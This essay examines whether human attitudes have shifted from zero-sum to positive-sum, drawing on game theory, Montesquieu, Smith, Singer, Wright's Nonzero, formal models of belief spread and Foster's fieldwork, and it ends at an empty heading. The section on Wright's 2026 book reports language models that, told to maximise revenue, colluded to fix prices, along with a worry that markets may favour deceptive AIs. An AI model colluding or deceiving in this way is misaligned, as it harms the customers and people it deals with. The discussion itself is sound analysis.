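# Have human attitudes moved from zero-sum to positive-sum, and will the trend continue?

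## What the claim says and who has made it

In a zero-sum situation, one party's gain equals the others' loss, so the total cannot change. For example, when a brother and sister divide a fixed inheritance, every extra pound for her comes out of his share. Some writers hold that people once saw most of life this way and have since learned to look for gains that both sides can share. A bolder version of the claim adds that this change will continue until beings of very different kinds live together in peace. The idea has supporters in philosophy, economics and popular science, though none of them defends all of it.

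### Payoffs

The vocabulary comes from game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose. Its founders, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, distinguished zero-sum from non-zero-sum games in the 1940s. The difference is easier to see in small tables than in definitions.

Suppose two farmers, A and B, dispute a strip of land between their fields, and quarrelling itself harms neither of them. Each can insist or give way. Each cell shows A's result first and B's second, both measured against what they had before.

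| | B gives way | B insists |
|---|---|---|
| **A gives way** | 0, 0 | −2, +2 |
| **A insists** | +2, −2 | 0, 0 |

The two numbers in every cell add up to zero, so nothing the farmers do can make them jointly richer or poorer, and they have very little to negotiate. In the next example, they have goods that they can exchange or steal.

| | B trades | B raids |
|---|---|---|
| **A trades** | +3, +3 | −3, +4 |
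| **A raids** | +4, −3 | −2, −2 |

Here the total rises by 6 if both trade and falls by 4 if both raid. Any situation in which the total can change is non-zero-sum. This one is also positive-sum, because some course of action (trading) raises the total.

However, the incentives in the table do not lead the farmers to that course. If A expects B to trade, A gains 4 by raiding and 3 by trading. If A expects B to raid, A loses 2 by raiding and 3 by trading. Raiding is better for A either way, and the same is true for B, so both raid and lose 2 each, which leaves them worse off than if they had never met. Game theorists call this structure the prisoner's dilemma, and it shows why "non-zero-sum" does not mean "friendly". A growing total also does not mean that everyone gains. When only one farmer raids, the total goes up by 1, but the other farmer loses 3.

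### Belief, environment and behaviour

A payoff table describes an environment. What people believe about their environment is a separate matter, and so is how they behave in it.

Suppose a town of a hundred households harvests 1,000 sacks of grain one year and, thanks to a better plough, 1,200 the next. One household's store grows from ten sacks to fifteen. The neighbours believe the town's supply of grain is fixed, so they conclude that the five extra sacks came from somebody else. They hold a zero-sum belief, the general belief that one person or group gains at the expense of others. The belief is false in this town because the extra sacks came from the larger harvest.

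They may buy and sell at the market every week, because each bargain suits them, without connecting this to their theory of the town. Or they may act on the theory and ban the plough, in which case the harvest stops growing and the belief comes true. In a zero-sum environment, where gains do come mostly at others' expense, the same belief is accurate.

Evidence of more trade shows that behaviour changed, and evidence of economic growth shows that the conditions people lived in changed, but neither shows what people thought.

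### The four steps

Laid out in order, the full claim runs:

1. People in the past held more zero-sum beliefs.
2. Those beliefs have weakened.
3. Whatever weakened them still operates.
4. It will also operate between beings of different kinds, such as humans and animals, or humans and artificial minds.

Each step can fail on its own. People in the past may have been no more prone to zero-sum belief than people are now, though the anthropologist George Foster's fieldwork among peasants suggests that some of them were. The belief may have weakened for a few generations and then strengthened again. The cause may have been a one-time event, like the jump in output that came with industrialisation, in which case even a real decline in the past would be weak evidence about the future. And a cause that works between people who can talk, trade and retaliate may have no effect where one party can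 do none of these things.

### Gentle commerce

The oldest of these arguments is about trade. In *The Spirit of the Laws* (1748), Montesquieu wrote that gentle manners and commerce go together, and that commerce naturally leads to peace. Two nations that trade come to depend on each other, since one has an interest in buying and the other in selling. He did not think trade had the same effect on individuals. Where people are moved only by the spirit of commerce, he wrote, they charge for even the small services they should do out of humanity.

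Adam Smith proposed a mechanism in his Glasgow lectures of the 1760s. He argued that a merchant who makes twenty contracts a day would lose more from a reputation for cheating than he could gain by it. Smith thought ambassadors cheat more readily because nations make treaties with one another only a few times in a century. In the second table, a farmer who raids a trading partner gains 1 more at that meeting than he would by trading, but he gives up 3 at every later meeting if the partner then refuses to deal with him.

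In *The Wealth of Nations* (1776), Smith came close to describing zero-sum belief itself. He complained that nations had learned to think their interest lay in beggaring their neighbours, so trade, which ought to be a bond of friendship, had become a source of discord. He blamed merchants and manufacturers who profited from protection. His account is good evidence that the belief was common among the people who made eighteenth-century trade policy. It gives little support to the idea that commerce dispels the belief, because he describes some of the people most deeply engaged in commerce as spreading it.

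The economist Albert Hirschman revived interest in the tradition in *The Passions and the Interests* (1977), under its French name, *doux commerce*. He also remarked how strange the phrase sounds coming from an age when the slave trade was at its height. The slave trade is a serious difficulty for the claim, because the mechanism gave buyers and sellers reason to be punctual and courteous with each other but not with the people they sold.

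Montesquieu and Smith mostly defend the claim that people still have a reason to behave well wherever they deal with each other repeatedly. This claim is about behaviour, and it leaves open whether traders come to believe that wealth can grow. Neither author gives a reason to expect repeated dealing to improve how people treat beings who have nothing to trade.

### Singer and reasoning

The philosopher Peter Singer proposes a different cause in *The Expanding Circle* (1981). The book is about the moral circle, the beings whose interests matter to a person or society. The image goes back to the Victorian historian W. E. H. Lecky, who described benevolence spreading from the family to a class, a nation, all humanity and finally animals.

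Singer starts by arguing that natural selection could produce altruism towards kin, towards those who return favours and, to some extent, towards one's own group. But people who live in groups and have language also have to justify themselves to one another, and they can't persuade others by saying "it was good for me". They have to give reasons their listeners can accept too, which means giving their own interests no more weight than their listeners' interests. Once they accept this within the group, they have trouble explaining why it shouldn't also apply to outsiders, because from any neutral standpoint their group is one among many. Singer compares reasoning to an escalator, because people step on for their own purposes but don't choose how far it takes them. He thinks it leads them to give the same weight to the interests of every creature that can suffer.

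Of these authors, Singer gives the strongest support to the extension to different kinds of beings. His argument covers pigs even though they have nothing to sell and cannot retaliate. He can also explain why the cause should persist, since people are unlikely to stop giving reasons.

A wide moral circle is different from a positive-sum view of the world. A person can care a great deal about strangers and still believe that whatever they receive, she must give up. Much charitable giving works this way. So even if Singer's thesis is completely right, zero-sum beliefs may not have weakened. People also often fail to act on arguments they find convincing, especially arguments about the treatment of pigs.

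### Wright's *Nonzero*

The American journalist Robert Wright comes closest to making the full claim. He published *Nonzero: The Logic of Human Destiny* in 1999 and has set out its argument in an essay, *Nonzero* (Metanexus), and in the book's introduction, which KurzweilAI reprinted as *The Storm Before the Calm* (2001).

Wright's argument begins with new technologies, especially for communication and transport, which make possible new kinds of interaction in which the parties' fortunes are not simply opposed. His extreme case is the crew of Apollo 13, whose three members would either all get home or all die. He calls this feature of a situation "non-zero-sumness" and defines it as a potential for overall gain or overall loss, depending on how people act.

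Next, social structures develop that turn the potential into actual gains. Some societies get much further than others. Fukuyama, in *Evolution's Hidden Purpose*, his review of the book, highlights Wright's contrast between the Shoshone, who had hardly any organisation above the family, and the peoples of the Pacific Northwest coast, who had something close to a government. Competition between societies speeds up the process because groups whose members cooperate well do better against rival groups, so a fair amount of the cooperation in Wright's history is preparation for conflict.

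The result is interdependence over ever greater distances. Wright traces the pattern from at least 15,000 years ago to his purchase of a Honda minivan, which put him in a mutually profitable relationship with thousands of workers in several countries. He admits that the strong often exploit the weak along the way, but his claim is about the balance over the long run.

The last part of the claim is about respect. Wright takes an example from Singer: in the fifth century BC, citizens of one Greek city could treat those of another as less than human, enslaving and sometimes massacring them, but the Greeks later came to think each other worthy of decent treatment. Wright explains that the cities needed one another against Persia. He argues that trade now has the same effect worldwide, because killing foreigners would make it harder to do business with them. Commerce, he writes for Metanexus,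 often fails to widen the web of affection, "but it does expand the web of tolerance."

The Greek example is weaker than he makes it sound, because needing each other evidently did not stop Greek cities from treating one another brutally. Allied cities turned back the great Persian invasion in 480 and 479 BC, but more than sixty years later Athens killed the men of Melos and enslaved the women and children.

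The example also shows how far Wright and Singer differ about why the circle widened, and the cause affects whether it will keep widening. If the cause was reasoning, the circle can grow to include creatures that are of no use to anyone. If it was interdependence, the circle will include only those whose cooperation is worth having, and it can shrink again when they are no longer needed.

Wright acknowledges that when people unite against an enemy, they tend to redirect their hatred more than reduce it. He calls this the "conservation of antipathy" but denies that it is a law. He argues that trade draws people together without requiring an enemy, and that shared dangers such as environmental collapse can unite them as invaders would. His evidence is an experiment by the psychologist Muzafer Sherif at a boys' summer camp. Contests for prizes led two groups to brawl, but common problems, such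 as a broken-down truck and a failed water pipe, later led some of the brawlers to become friends. The experiment is suggestive, but results from a summer camp may not hold for the whole planet.

Of the four steps, *Nonzero* mainly defends the claim that the cause still operates. It rests on a history of environments in which payoffs changed first, then institutions, then manners. It says little about beliefs, which matter more in Wright's later book on religion. According to Carnegie Council's *The Evolution of God* (2010), a page for a talk he gave there, he holds that a religion which sees its relation to outsiders as zero-sum will turn exclusive and violent, while one that sees the relation as non-zero-sum will adjust its theology to suit. This is a claim about belief, but it makes belief follow the perceived payoffs, and payoffs can get worse.

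### What reviewers made of it

Andrew Berry, in the London Review of Books, doubted that the growth of complexity needed Wright's explanation. The first living things were about as simple as living things can be, so any change in maximum complexity had to be an increase. The same goes for societies that start out as small bands. One would expect random change from a minimum to produce such growth, without any force driving it. (Berry takes the biological point from Stephen Jay Gould, and notes that John Maynard Smith, who usually disagreed with Gould, accepted it.) Besides, nobody can rerun history with one thing changed to see whether it comes out the same.

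Wright had already answered the objection from contingency by treating separate continents as separate runs of history. Cities arose independently in the Middle East, China and Central America, and Fukuyama mentions agriculture as another case of repeated invention. This is decent evidence that something pushed societies in the same direction in several places, and it weakens the objection. Berry grants that the pattern is interesting but asks what caused it. City life requires cooperation, but so does anything made of parts that work together, including a mammal and its organs. Saying that cooperation leads to complexity is therefore nearly a truism, and the direction looks like something read into the historical record afterwards.

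Wright's defence of the word "destiny" does not remove the worry. He uses it to mean something exceedingly likely, as a poppy seed is destined to become a poppy, though some seeds are eaten instead. But people know what poppy seeds do because they have watched a great many of them, and they have only one, unfinished human history to watch.

The psychologist Steven Pinker, later known for his figures on the decline of violence, debated this with Wright in the magazine *Slate*. Pinker said that natural selection favours whatever helps genes replicate, and that cooperation is only one of the things that have increased as a result. Weapons have also grown steadily deadlier, he said, but nobody calls that our destiny. He thought human-like intelligence was no more bound to appear than an elephant's trunk. Wright replied that intelligence, unlike a trunk, starts cultural evolution, which is much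 faster than the biological kind. His reply seems correct but incomplete.

Pinker raised a more damaging objection to the idea that the trend will continue. He predicted that cooperation will level off where the pleasure of having more than before is balanced by the pleasure of having more than the neighbours. The second pleasure comes from positional goods, such as rank, whose value depends on others having less. Growth cannot give everyone more of these, and the reply about elephants does not address this objection.

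Peterson (2000), in *Better all the time*, complained that Wright generalizes too broadly and finds something good to say about nearly every disaster, including the sack of Rome. Peterson added that a century of two world wars and genocide had left readers with little taste for theories of progress. Wright does allow that history can move in the direction his theory predicts at "massive, wrenching human cost". That concession reconciles the theory with the twentieth century, but it also makes the theory compatible with almost anything short of extinction.

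Fukuyama was the most sympathetic of the critics, having himself argued that history has a direction, and his objection may be the hardest to meet. He argues that most games have several stable outcomes, many of them bad, whereas Wright sometimes writes as if each problem of cooperation had only one solution. A dictatorship and a constitutional democracy can both provide public goods. Societies also get stuck, and Fukuyama cites economists who think that China spent most of a millennium in a poor but stable state. He concludes that the direction may be clear over thousands of years but tells people very little over a decade or a generation. World governance might solve the coordination problem but arrive as a police state, after nuclear war and epidemics.

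### Wright on artificial minds

Wright has since taken up the question of different kinds of beings himself in *The God Test*, published in June 2026. The book applies to artificial intelligence an argument that Scialabba (2026), in *AI*, describes as similar to that of *Nonzero*. Wright borrows the idea of a "noosphere", a thinking layer around the Earth, from the Jesuit palaeontologist Pierre Teilhard de Chardin. He now expects something like a global brain whose neurons are increasingly AIs as well as human brains (quoted in Undark, 2026).

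Most of the mutual gain he has in mind is still between humans. In *The God We Deserve*, an interview on The Cognitive Revolution, he says that AI strengthens the case for cooperation among nations an order of magnitude more than earlier technologies did, because no country can protect itself alone against an engineered pandemic or a self-spreading hacking program. He is much more guarded about relations with the machines themselves. In the same interview, he says that AI is "not necessarily an enemy" and that a relationship that benefits both sides is possible. The conversation between Rozenshtein and Wright (2026) in *Scaling Laws* leaves open whether people will manage to build a superintelligence that they know will treat them well.

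He has two reasons for doubt. Buyers may prefer AIs that deceive on their behalf, for instance by hiding a weak bargaining position, and then the market will select for deception whatever the designers intend. He also describes an experiment in which two language models, each told to maximise revenue and allowed to talk to the other, settled into fixing prices. The arrangement was positive-sum for the models, but customers would have paid more, so AIs that are good at finding mutual gains can still leave humans out of them.

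So Wright extends the framework but not the forecast. The new book's title refers to the kind of test God sets in the Bible, which offers salvation to people who mend their ways. Wright told Lichtenberg (2026), in *Robert Wright sees an ‘earthquake’ coming from AI*, that a good outcome depends on global coordination and on people getting better at seeing past their own perspective. He cites Singer's book as evidence that humanity has already improved morally, with some backsliding, and could do so again. But the new book makes moral improvement a condition of getting through safely, whereas *Nonzero* treated moral regard as something that follows from growing interdependence.

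His view of what people might owe to an AI isn't based on interdependence either. He told Rozenshtein that how people treat such a system matters if there is something it is like to be one, and that nobody can check whether there is. This is close to Singer's test, the capacity to suffer, and it would apply equally to a machine that had nothing to offer in return.

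## Models of how zero-sum and positive-sum beliefs spread

Singer and Wright each name a force that could push attitudes in one direction, but neither explains how beliefs about payoffs spread through a population or when a false belief can survive in one. Economists and biologists have recently built mathematical models of this. They make assumptions about whom people meet, what they gain and whom they copy, then calculate which beliefs become common. The models can show what conditions would make zero-sum beliefs decline. Historical evidence is needed to establish whether those conditions ever held and whether the beliefs did decline.

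### When accurate beliefs win

*The evolution of zero-sum and positive-sum worldviews* (Gavrilets and Seabright, 2025) models a large population whose members meet at random in pairs. Each meeting is zero-sum with probability q and positive-sum with probability 1 − q. Each person forms a belief about which kind it is and then puts effort into competing, cooperating or both.

In this model, each person chooses a level of competitive effort, x, and a level of cooperative effort, y. In a zero-sum meeting, competitive effort brings a person b₀x and takes the same amount from their partner. In a positive-sum meeting, cooperative effort brings b₁y to each of them. Effort reduces a person's net gain by ½c₀x² + ½c₁y² in both kinds of meeting, so someone who misreads the meeting loses by making effort that achieves nothing. A person's best choice is x = b₀/c₀ and y = 0 if they expect a zero-sum meeting,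 and x = 0 and y = b₁/c₁ if they expect a positive-sum one.

If all the b's and c's equal 2, each person puts in one unit of effort, and the payoffs (A's first) are:

| | Zero-sum meeting | Positive-sum meeting |
|---|---|---|
| Both compete | −1, −1 | −1, −1 |
| A competes, B cooperates | +1, −3 | +1, +1 |
| Both cooperate | −1, −1 | +3, +3 |

The payoffs in the zero-sum column add up to slightly less than zero. One person wins what the other loses, but both spend effort, so two people who compete are together worse off than if they hadn't.

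In the table, misreading either kind of meeting lowers a person's payoff by 2, whatever the partner does. In general, the loss is r₀ + r₁, where r₀ = b₀²/2c₀ is the payoff to someone who reads a zero-sum meeting correctly while the partner misreads it, and r₁ = b₁²/2c₁ is the corresponding payoff in a positive-sum meeting. Both are 1 in the table.

The population contains two types of people. The zero-sum type always recognises a zero-sum meeting but mistakes a positive-sum one for zero-sum with probability δ. The positive-sum type makes the opposite mistake at the same rate. So the zero-sum type is wrong in a fraction (1 − q)δ of all meetings and the positive-sum type in a fraction qδ. Multiplying the difference by the cost of a mistake gives s, the average payoff of the zero-sum type minus that of the positive-sum type:

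s = (r₀ + r₁)δ(2q − 1)

If p is the share of the population that belongs to the zero-sum type, it changes over time according to

dp/dt = sp(1 − p)

Biologists call this the replicator equation. It applies if people with higher payoffs have more children who inherit their outlook, or if young people copy whoever is doing well. The factor p(1 − p) makes change slow when nearly everyone is the same type.

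Suppose r₀ = r₁ = 1, δ = 0.2 and q = 0.4, so that most meetings are positive-sum. The zero-sum type is wrong in 12% of meetings and the positive-sum type in 8%, so s = −0.08. The zero-sum type then falls from 90% of the population to 10% in about 55 time units. The equations don't fix the length of a unit. If it were a generation, the change would take more than a thousand years, but if people copied their neighbours every year, it would take about 55 years.

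If q is then set to 0.6, the sign of s flips, and the zero-sum type climbs from 10% back to 90% in another 55 units. In this basic model, the environment determines which way beliefs move. Zero-sum beliefs decline if positive-sum meetings become more common than zero-sum ones, and the decline reverses if positive-sum meetings become rare again.

Which type spreads depends on how often each is wrong, so the type suited to the more common kind of meeting doesn't always win. Gavrilets and Seabright also let the two error rates differ, since the causes of excessive suspicion have little to do with the causes of excessive trust. News reports may cover robberies more than kindness to strangers, for instance, while churches and charities advertise their good works and hide their scandals. If q stays at 0.4 and the positive-sum type's error rate stays at 0.2, but the zero-sum type's rate is halved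 to 0.1, the zero-sum type is wrong in only 6% of meetings, compared with 8% for the positive-sum type. The zero-sum type then takes over even though most meetings are positive-sum.

Nothing people do in the model changes q, whereas the town's ban on the plough or the institutions in Wright's history would. This omission is important because if people's beliefs led them to change q, a shift in beliefs in either direction could reinforce itself.

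### Meeting people like oneself

Accurate beliefs prevail only when people meet at random, but most people tend to interact with others who share their beliefs or type, which is called assortative matching. Gavrilets and Seabright assume that a fraction ρ of people meet their own type and the rest meet anyone. If r₀ = r₁, the positive-sum type then prevails whenever q is below (1 + ρ)/2, compared with 1/2 when everyone meets at random.

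If ρ is 0.3, the threshold is 0.65. If 60% of meetings are zero-sum, the positive-sum type then takes over even though it makes more mistakes, because its mistakes help its partners. When two people of this type meet, they never miss a chance to cooperate, and they sometimes fail to fight when the meeting is zero-sum. The zero-sum type's mistakes hurt its partners, and matching makes those partners more likely to be of the same type.

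A society could become more positive-sum in outlook even if its circumstances did not improve, provided that like-minded people found it easier to deal with one another. But Gavrilets and Seabright warn that people may not pair up this way, because those who see the world as zero-sum have good reason to seek out trusting partners, who resist less.

### Beliefs that outlast their environment

People also like to agree with those around them. Gavrilets and Seabright give each person a psychological reward that grows with the share of contacts who hold the same view. With α as the strength of this conformity, the equation becomes

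dp/dt = sp(1 − p) + αp(1 − p)(2p − 1)

The new term is positive when the zero-sum type is in the majority and negative when it is in the minority, so it favours whichever view is already more common. (If people also match with their own type, α shrinks to α(1 − ρ), because those who mostly meet people like themselves feel less pressure from everyone else.)

When α is smaller than the size of s, the belief with the higher payoff still takes over, and conformity only delays it. When α is larger, the population has a tipping point at p* = ½(1 − s/α), and the outcome depends on which side of it the population starts. In the earlier case, where 60% of meetings are positive-sum and s is −0.08, an α of 0.2 puts the tipping point at 0.7. A population that starts with 90% zero-sum types then moves to 100% and stays there, whereas without conformity most of it would have become positive-sum after 55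 time units.

A belief can therefore outlast the environment that produced it, which Gavrilets and Seabright call a "cultural evolutionary mismatch". With the same numbers, a population that almost unanimously holds the zero-sum view will keep it until fewer than a quarter of meetings are zero-sum. Once it has switched, it won't switch back until more than three quarters are zero-sum. When the share is between a quarter and three quarters, two societies in identical circumstances can hold opposite views because their pasts were different.

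This matters for the claim about history because conformity can preserve both zero-sum and positive-sum beliefs after conditions change. Peasants may pass on a zero-sum outlook to grandchildren who live in a growing economy, where it no longer fits. Finding that outlook among the grandchildren would therefore be poor evidence that they still live in a zero-sum environment. Similarly, a generation that grew up with mutual gains could stay optimistic through a long stagnation and then lose that optimism quite suddenly, with little sign of the change in earlier surveys.

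Gavrilets and Seabright expect mismatches to be more common in "tight" societies, which have strong norms and little tolerance for people who break them. They treat each meeting as an independent draw with the same q and leave long good and bad spells to later work. They also leave out social networks and any third worldview.

### Cultural authorities

The last addition to the model is an authority with an interest in what others believe, such as a politician, preacher or broadcaster. An authority that promotes the zero-sum view converts positive-sum types at a rate β, which adds β(1 − p) to the equation.

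Without conformity, if the authority promotes the view with the lower payoff, it can sustain that view but may not be able to spread it to everyone. The zero-sum share settles at β/|s|, where the authority converts people as fast as higher payoffs draw others away. With s = −0.08 and β = 0.02, that is a quarter of the population.

Conformity makes the response abrupt. If α is 0.1 and everyone starts as a positive-sum type, an authority with β = 0.04 raises the zero-sum share to 40% at most. With β = 0.041, the share eventually reaches 100%. If the authority then shuts down, everyone stays zero-sum, because conformity is now stronger than the payoff disadvantage.

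An authority gains even more if it can get its followers to deal mainly with each other while the rest of the population keeps mixing at random. Gavrilets and Seabright suggest that Fox News, which launched in the United States in 1996, did this by promoting the view that immigration does harm and giving regular viewers a sense of community. They add a simple financial model in which more persuasive programming costs more and a larger audience brings in more income, and find conditions under which spreading a false zero-sum view pays for itself. They cite an estimate that the channel's launch raised the Republican vote in 2008 by six percentage points. This is evidence that broadcasters can change votes, but it doesn't show that they change people's general view of the world. Gavrilets and Seabright don't think such rhetoric is limited to one party, and they also quote Bernie Sanders on work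 visas and Oxfam on abolishing billionaires.

The model applies equally to an authority that promotes the positive-sum view. Two equally strong authorities on opposite sides can weaken the effect of conformity, since each finds more people to convert when its own side is small. Gavrilets and Seabright mention South Africa's Truth and Reconciliation Commission as an ambitious attempt to change the outlook of a whole society, but they know of no rigorous evaluation of it or of similar efforts, so it is unclear whether any have succeeded.

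### Beliefs that discourage effort

Foster argued that the peasants he described saw all good things as existing in a fixed amount, a view he called the "image of limited good". He thought this view also explained their envy, fear of witchcraft and low regard for ambition. In *Zero-Sum Environments, the Evolution of Effort-Suppressing Beliefs, and Economic Development*, Bergeron, Carvalho and colleagues (2023) ask why beliefs that make people work less would spread.

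In their model, effort x costs ½x and produces A√x, where A is the state of technology. A fraction z of what one person produces comes out of the partner's pocket. If z is 1, the two are like shopkeepers fighting over a fixed set of customers. If z is 0, neither affects the other. A person may also hold a discouraging belief of strength θ, which makes the return to effort look smaller than it is by that fraction. Someone who thinks that envious neighbours will magically destroy half the harvest has a θ of 0.5. (Bergeron and colleagues write α for z.)

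Take two shopkeepers with A = 1 and z = 1. With accurate beliefs a shopkeeper puts in an effort of 1, and with a θ of 0.5 only 0.25. A's payoffs are:

| | B has accurate beliefs | B has the discouraging belief |
|---|---|---|
| **A has accurate beliefs** | −0.5 | 0 |
| **A has the discouraging belief** | −0.625 | −0.125 |

This is another prisoner's dilemma. Each shopkeeper does better with accurate beliefs, but two discouraged shopkeepers lose much less than two with accurate beliefs, because they waste less effort trying to take each other's customers.

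The discouraging belief therefore dies out when shopkeepers meet at random, but it can spread when those who hold it are more likely to meet each other. Holding the belief lowers a shopkeeper's payoff by 0.125, and having a partner who holds it raises that payoff by 0.5, so the belief spreads if holding it raises the chance of meeting such a partner by more than 0.25. Bergeron and colleagues prove a general version. If ρ is again the chance of being matched with one's own type (they write σ), the belief that eventually takes over has strength θ* = ρz, provided somebody holds it to begin with. The accurate belief disappears whenever ρ and z are both above zero and a mild enough discouraging belief is available.

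Matching similar people with each other sustains false optimism in Gavrilets and Seabright's model and false pessimism in Bergeron and colleagues' model. In both, people benefit from matching when their mistakes help others like them. When partners can cooperate, the helpful mistake is to trust too much. Bergeron and colleagues' model has no cooperation, so a shopkeeper can help other shopkeepers only by trying less hard, which false pessimism leads them to do.

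The mistaken beliefs that spread in this model are about the return to one's own effort. The shopkeepers know how zero-sum their street is. The model therefore explains why witchcraft beliefs and contempt for ambition might accompany a correct belief that the world is zero-sum, but not why anyone would believe the world is zero-sum when it isn't.

Bergeron and colleagues use their model to predict that, within one society, people with moderate discouraging beliefs should have the highest incomes, but that, for realistic degrees of matching, people with accurate beliefs should feel best about their lives. Across societies, they expect more zero-sum places to have stronger discouraging beliefs and be poorer. They report support for these predictions from the Democratic Republic of Congo and from international surveys, in which people who grew up during slower economic growth also tend to hold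 more zero-sum views.

Since θ* is proportional to z, discouraging beliefs should weaken as an economy becomes less zero-sum, but only after "enough time" has passed since the change. If people hold a θ of 0.3 and z drops to zero, they put in about half the effort they should (0.7² = 0.49), but their payoff is only 9% lower because they also expend less effort. A loss that small for each person could let the belief persist for a long time, even if it holds back the whole economy.

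### Attitudes to risk

Mengesha, Sun and Roy (2026), in *Cognitive biases shape the evolution of zero-sum norms*, try to explain the persistence of zero-sum attitudes by how people weigh risks. In their model, a population can settle on which game it plays. For example, farmers who share an irrigation system may, with the same water supply, approach its upkeep as a temptation to let others do the work or as a job that everyone does if everyone else does.

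One model covers a range of two-player games, including the prisoner's dilemma, and assumes that people choose better options more often, but not always. Ways of interacting that earn more against the full mix of games become more common. If people are neutral about risk, the population settles on games in which both players gain by coordinating. If people dislike risk, it moves to the prisoner's dilemma or to "deadlock", a game in which neither player has any reason to cooperate. Adding loss aversion, which makes a loss hurt more than an equal gain pleases, brings the population back to coordination in most cases. Deadlock can still occur if people are strongly risk-averse and almost always choose the better option.

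Mengesha and colleagues conclude that campaigns to persuade people that the world is positive-sum will fail if the risks those people face stay the same, because those they persuade will cooperate and others will exploit them. Insurance and safety nets should work better. If so, security would be another possible cause of any historical shift, alongside trade and reasoning.

But the evidence for this is weak. The result reverses when the assumed attitude to losses changes, and Mengesha and colleagues leave testing against real data to future work. None of the games they consider is strictly zero-sum, so their "zero-sum norms" are really norms of competition. A norm in the model also combines a view of the situation with a way of acting in it, so it is hard to tell whether beliefs have changed or only behaviour.

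### When zero-sum rules pay

All this assumes that a mistaken zero-sum outlook harms the person who holds it. Hargreaves Heap and Seven (2026) question that assumption in *How damaging is zero-sum thinking to an agent's interests*. They trace it to Smith's attack on protectionism and to an argument by the economists Armen Alchian and Milton Friedman that competition drives out firms that fail to maximise profit.

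In a two-person zero-sum game it is sensible to look at the worst that could happen under each option and choose the one whose worst case is least bad. This rule is called maximin. Hargreaves Heap and Seven suppose that people who see the world as zero-sum use it everywhere, and compare them with people who play a Nash equilibrium, a pair of choices in which each is the best reply to the other. One of their examples is a game with three options, where the numbers rank the outcomes for each player from 1 (worst) to 9 (best):

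| | B chooses K | B chooses L | B chooses M |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A chooses K** | 1, 1 | 2, 9 | 7, 8 |
| **A chooses L** | 9, 2 | 5, 5 | 3, 4 |
| **A chooses M** | 8, 7 | 4, 3 | 6, 6 |

The worst outcomes for A are 1 under K, 3 under L and 4 under M, so a maximin player chooses M. In the only equilibrium where nobody randomises, both players choose L. Two maximin players get 6 each, while two equilibrium players get 5 each. When a maximin player meets an equilibrium player, the maximin player gets 4 and the other gets 3.

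So players who use the cautious rule do better with each other and also come out ahead in mixed company, but the rule still might not spread. A lone maximin player among equilibrium players gets 4, while the equilibrium players get 5 from each other. And in a population of maximin players, someone who chooses K gets 7 while the others get 6 from each other, so K-players would multiply. Hargreaves Heap and Seven reply that this doesn't harm maximin players, since they get 8 when they meet a K-player. That is a good reason to think the rule doesn't hurt the people who use it, but a weaker reason to think it would last. Hargreaves Heap and Seven have a stronger example, in which players randomise. Maximin players then earn 6.125 with each other, compared with 5.75 for equilibrium players, and a few maximin players could take over a population of equilibrium players.

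When each player has only two options, maximin players never do better than every equilibrium. In the farmers' trading game, for instance, maximin and equilibrium play both lead to raiding. Once one player has a third option, maximin players can do better than every equilibrium. Small changes in the payoffs don't remove their advantage in such games, or the advantage of equilibrium players in games where they do better. Hargreaves Heap and Seven claim only that there is no general reason, based on payoffs, to expect zero-sum thinking to die out.

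That is enough to limit the basic result of Gavrilets and Seabright. In their model, a mistake always lowers a person's payoff by r₀ + r₁ because the best action never depends on what the partner does. They assumed this to keep the mathematics manageable. In many real dealings, such as bargaining and pricing, the best action does depend on the other side, and a wrong view of the situation can then leave someone better off. How often zero-sum thinkers use maximin is a separate question about behaviour, which the mathematics cannot answer.

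### Rejecting a shared gain without a zero-sum belief

Conversely, people can act as if the world were zero-sum when they know it isn't. Ali, Mihm and Siga (2025), in *The Political Economy of Zero-Sum Thinking*, give an example with three voters, Ann, Bella and Carol. A reform would give two of them 2 each and take 3 from the third. The total goes up by 1, and a voter who knows nothing more has a two-in-three chance of being a winner, so on average she gains. Each voter has a small chance of having privately learned whether she is a winner.

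Suppose that voters who know they would win vote for the reform and everyone else votes against it. Ann doesn't know whether she would win, and her vote matters only if Bella and Carol split. If they do, the one who voted for the reform must know that she would win. The other is probably as uninformed as Ann, so one winning place is left for the two of them. Ann's chance of winning has then dropped to about one half, so she expects to lose 0.5 and votes against the reform. The other uninformed voters do the same, and the reform almost certainly fails, although all three would have supported it if they had known that none of them had inside information.

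In a second equilibrium, uninformed voters support the reform and it passes. Ali and colleagues also show that the problem arises when voters can learn who is first in line, and goes away if they can learn only about the overall result, such as how many people will gain.

None of the three voters thinks that wealth is fixed or reasons incorrectly. Votes against free trade or immigration are therefore weak evidence of zero-sum belief, and such votes could increase because people's suspicions about what their neighbours know have changed.

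## Fieldwork in small-scale and pre-industrial societies

Nobody asked the peasants or hunter-gatherers of past centuries whether one person's gain is another's loss, so the case that they thought so rests mostly on the work of twentieth-century anthropologists who lived among people still farming or foraging in roughly the old ways. The most influential of them, George Foster, initially based his argument on one Mexican village.

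### Foster in Tzintzuntzan

Foster (1965), in *Peasant Society and the Image of Limited Good*, saw the image of limited good in how villagers in Tzintzuntzan, Michoacán, thought about love, health and honour as well as land and wealth. On this view, a family that gets ahead must have taken something from someone else. Since it is often unclear who has lost, everyone has reason to worry.

Much of Foster's evidence is about concealment. When he traced how new pottery techniques had spread, no potter would admit to learning one from a neighbour. They tapped their temples and said they had dreamed it up themselves. Peasants rarely complimented each other, and Foster thought this was because praising a man's success warns him that people have noticed it. Those who visibly got ahead risked gossip, slander, witchcraft and sometimes violence. They could make peace by spending their savings on fireworks,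 candles and food for a religious festival, which gave them prestige in return. Foster calls this prestige harmless, which is hard to reconcile with his claim that villagers treat respect and status as limited too.

Some of these beliefs were more accurate than others. Foster concedes that, on wealth, the peasant is "usually very near the truth". Land had run short long ago, tools had hardly changed in centuries, and extra work brought in almost nothing. Villagers were also roughly right about honour, because it is partly a positional good. But many people in Latin America also believed, falsely, that the body never replaces lost blood, and Foster thought this might explain why so few would donate it.

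If peasants were right that nobody in the village could get richer except at a neighbour's expense, then descendants who gave up that belief as the economy grew were adjusting to new circumstances rather than correcting their grandparents' mistake.

Foster found similar behaviour in accounts of Guatemala, Egypt, Greece, India and southern Italy, and he proposed that the image of limited good was a feature of "classic peasant societies" in general. He presented these cases as illustrations and invited other anthropologists to test the idea. For each custom, he asked what unspoken assumption would make it reasonable, and then looked for the assumption the answers shared. He inferred the belief from behaviour, and no villager ever told him that good things are limited. Other beliefs could produce the same behaviour. For example, a potter may hide his savings because he thinks his neighbours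 are envious, or because he doesn't want to lend them money.

### Scarcity and reciprocity

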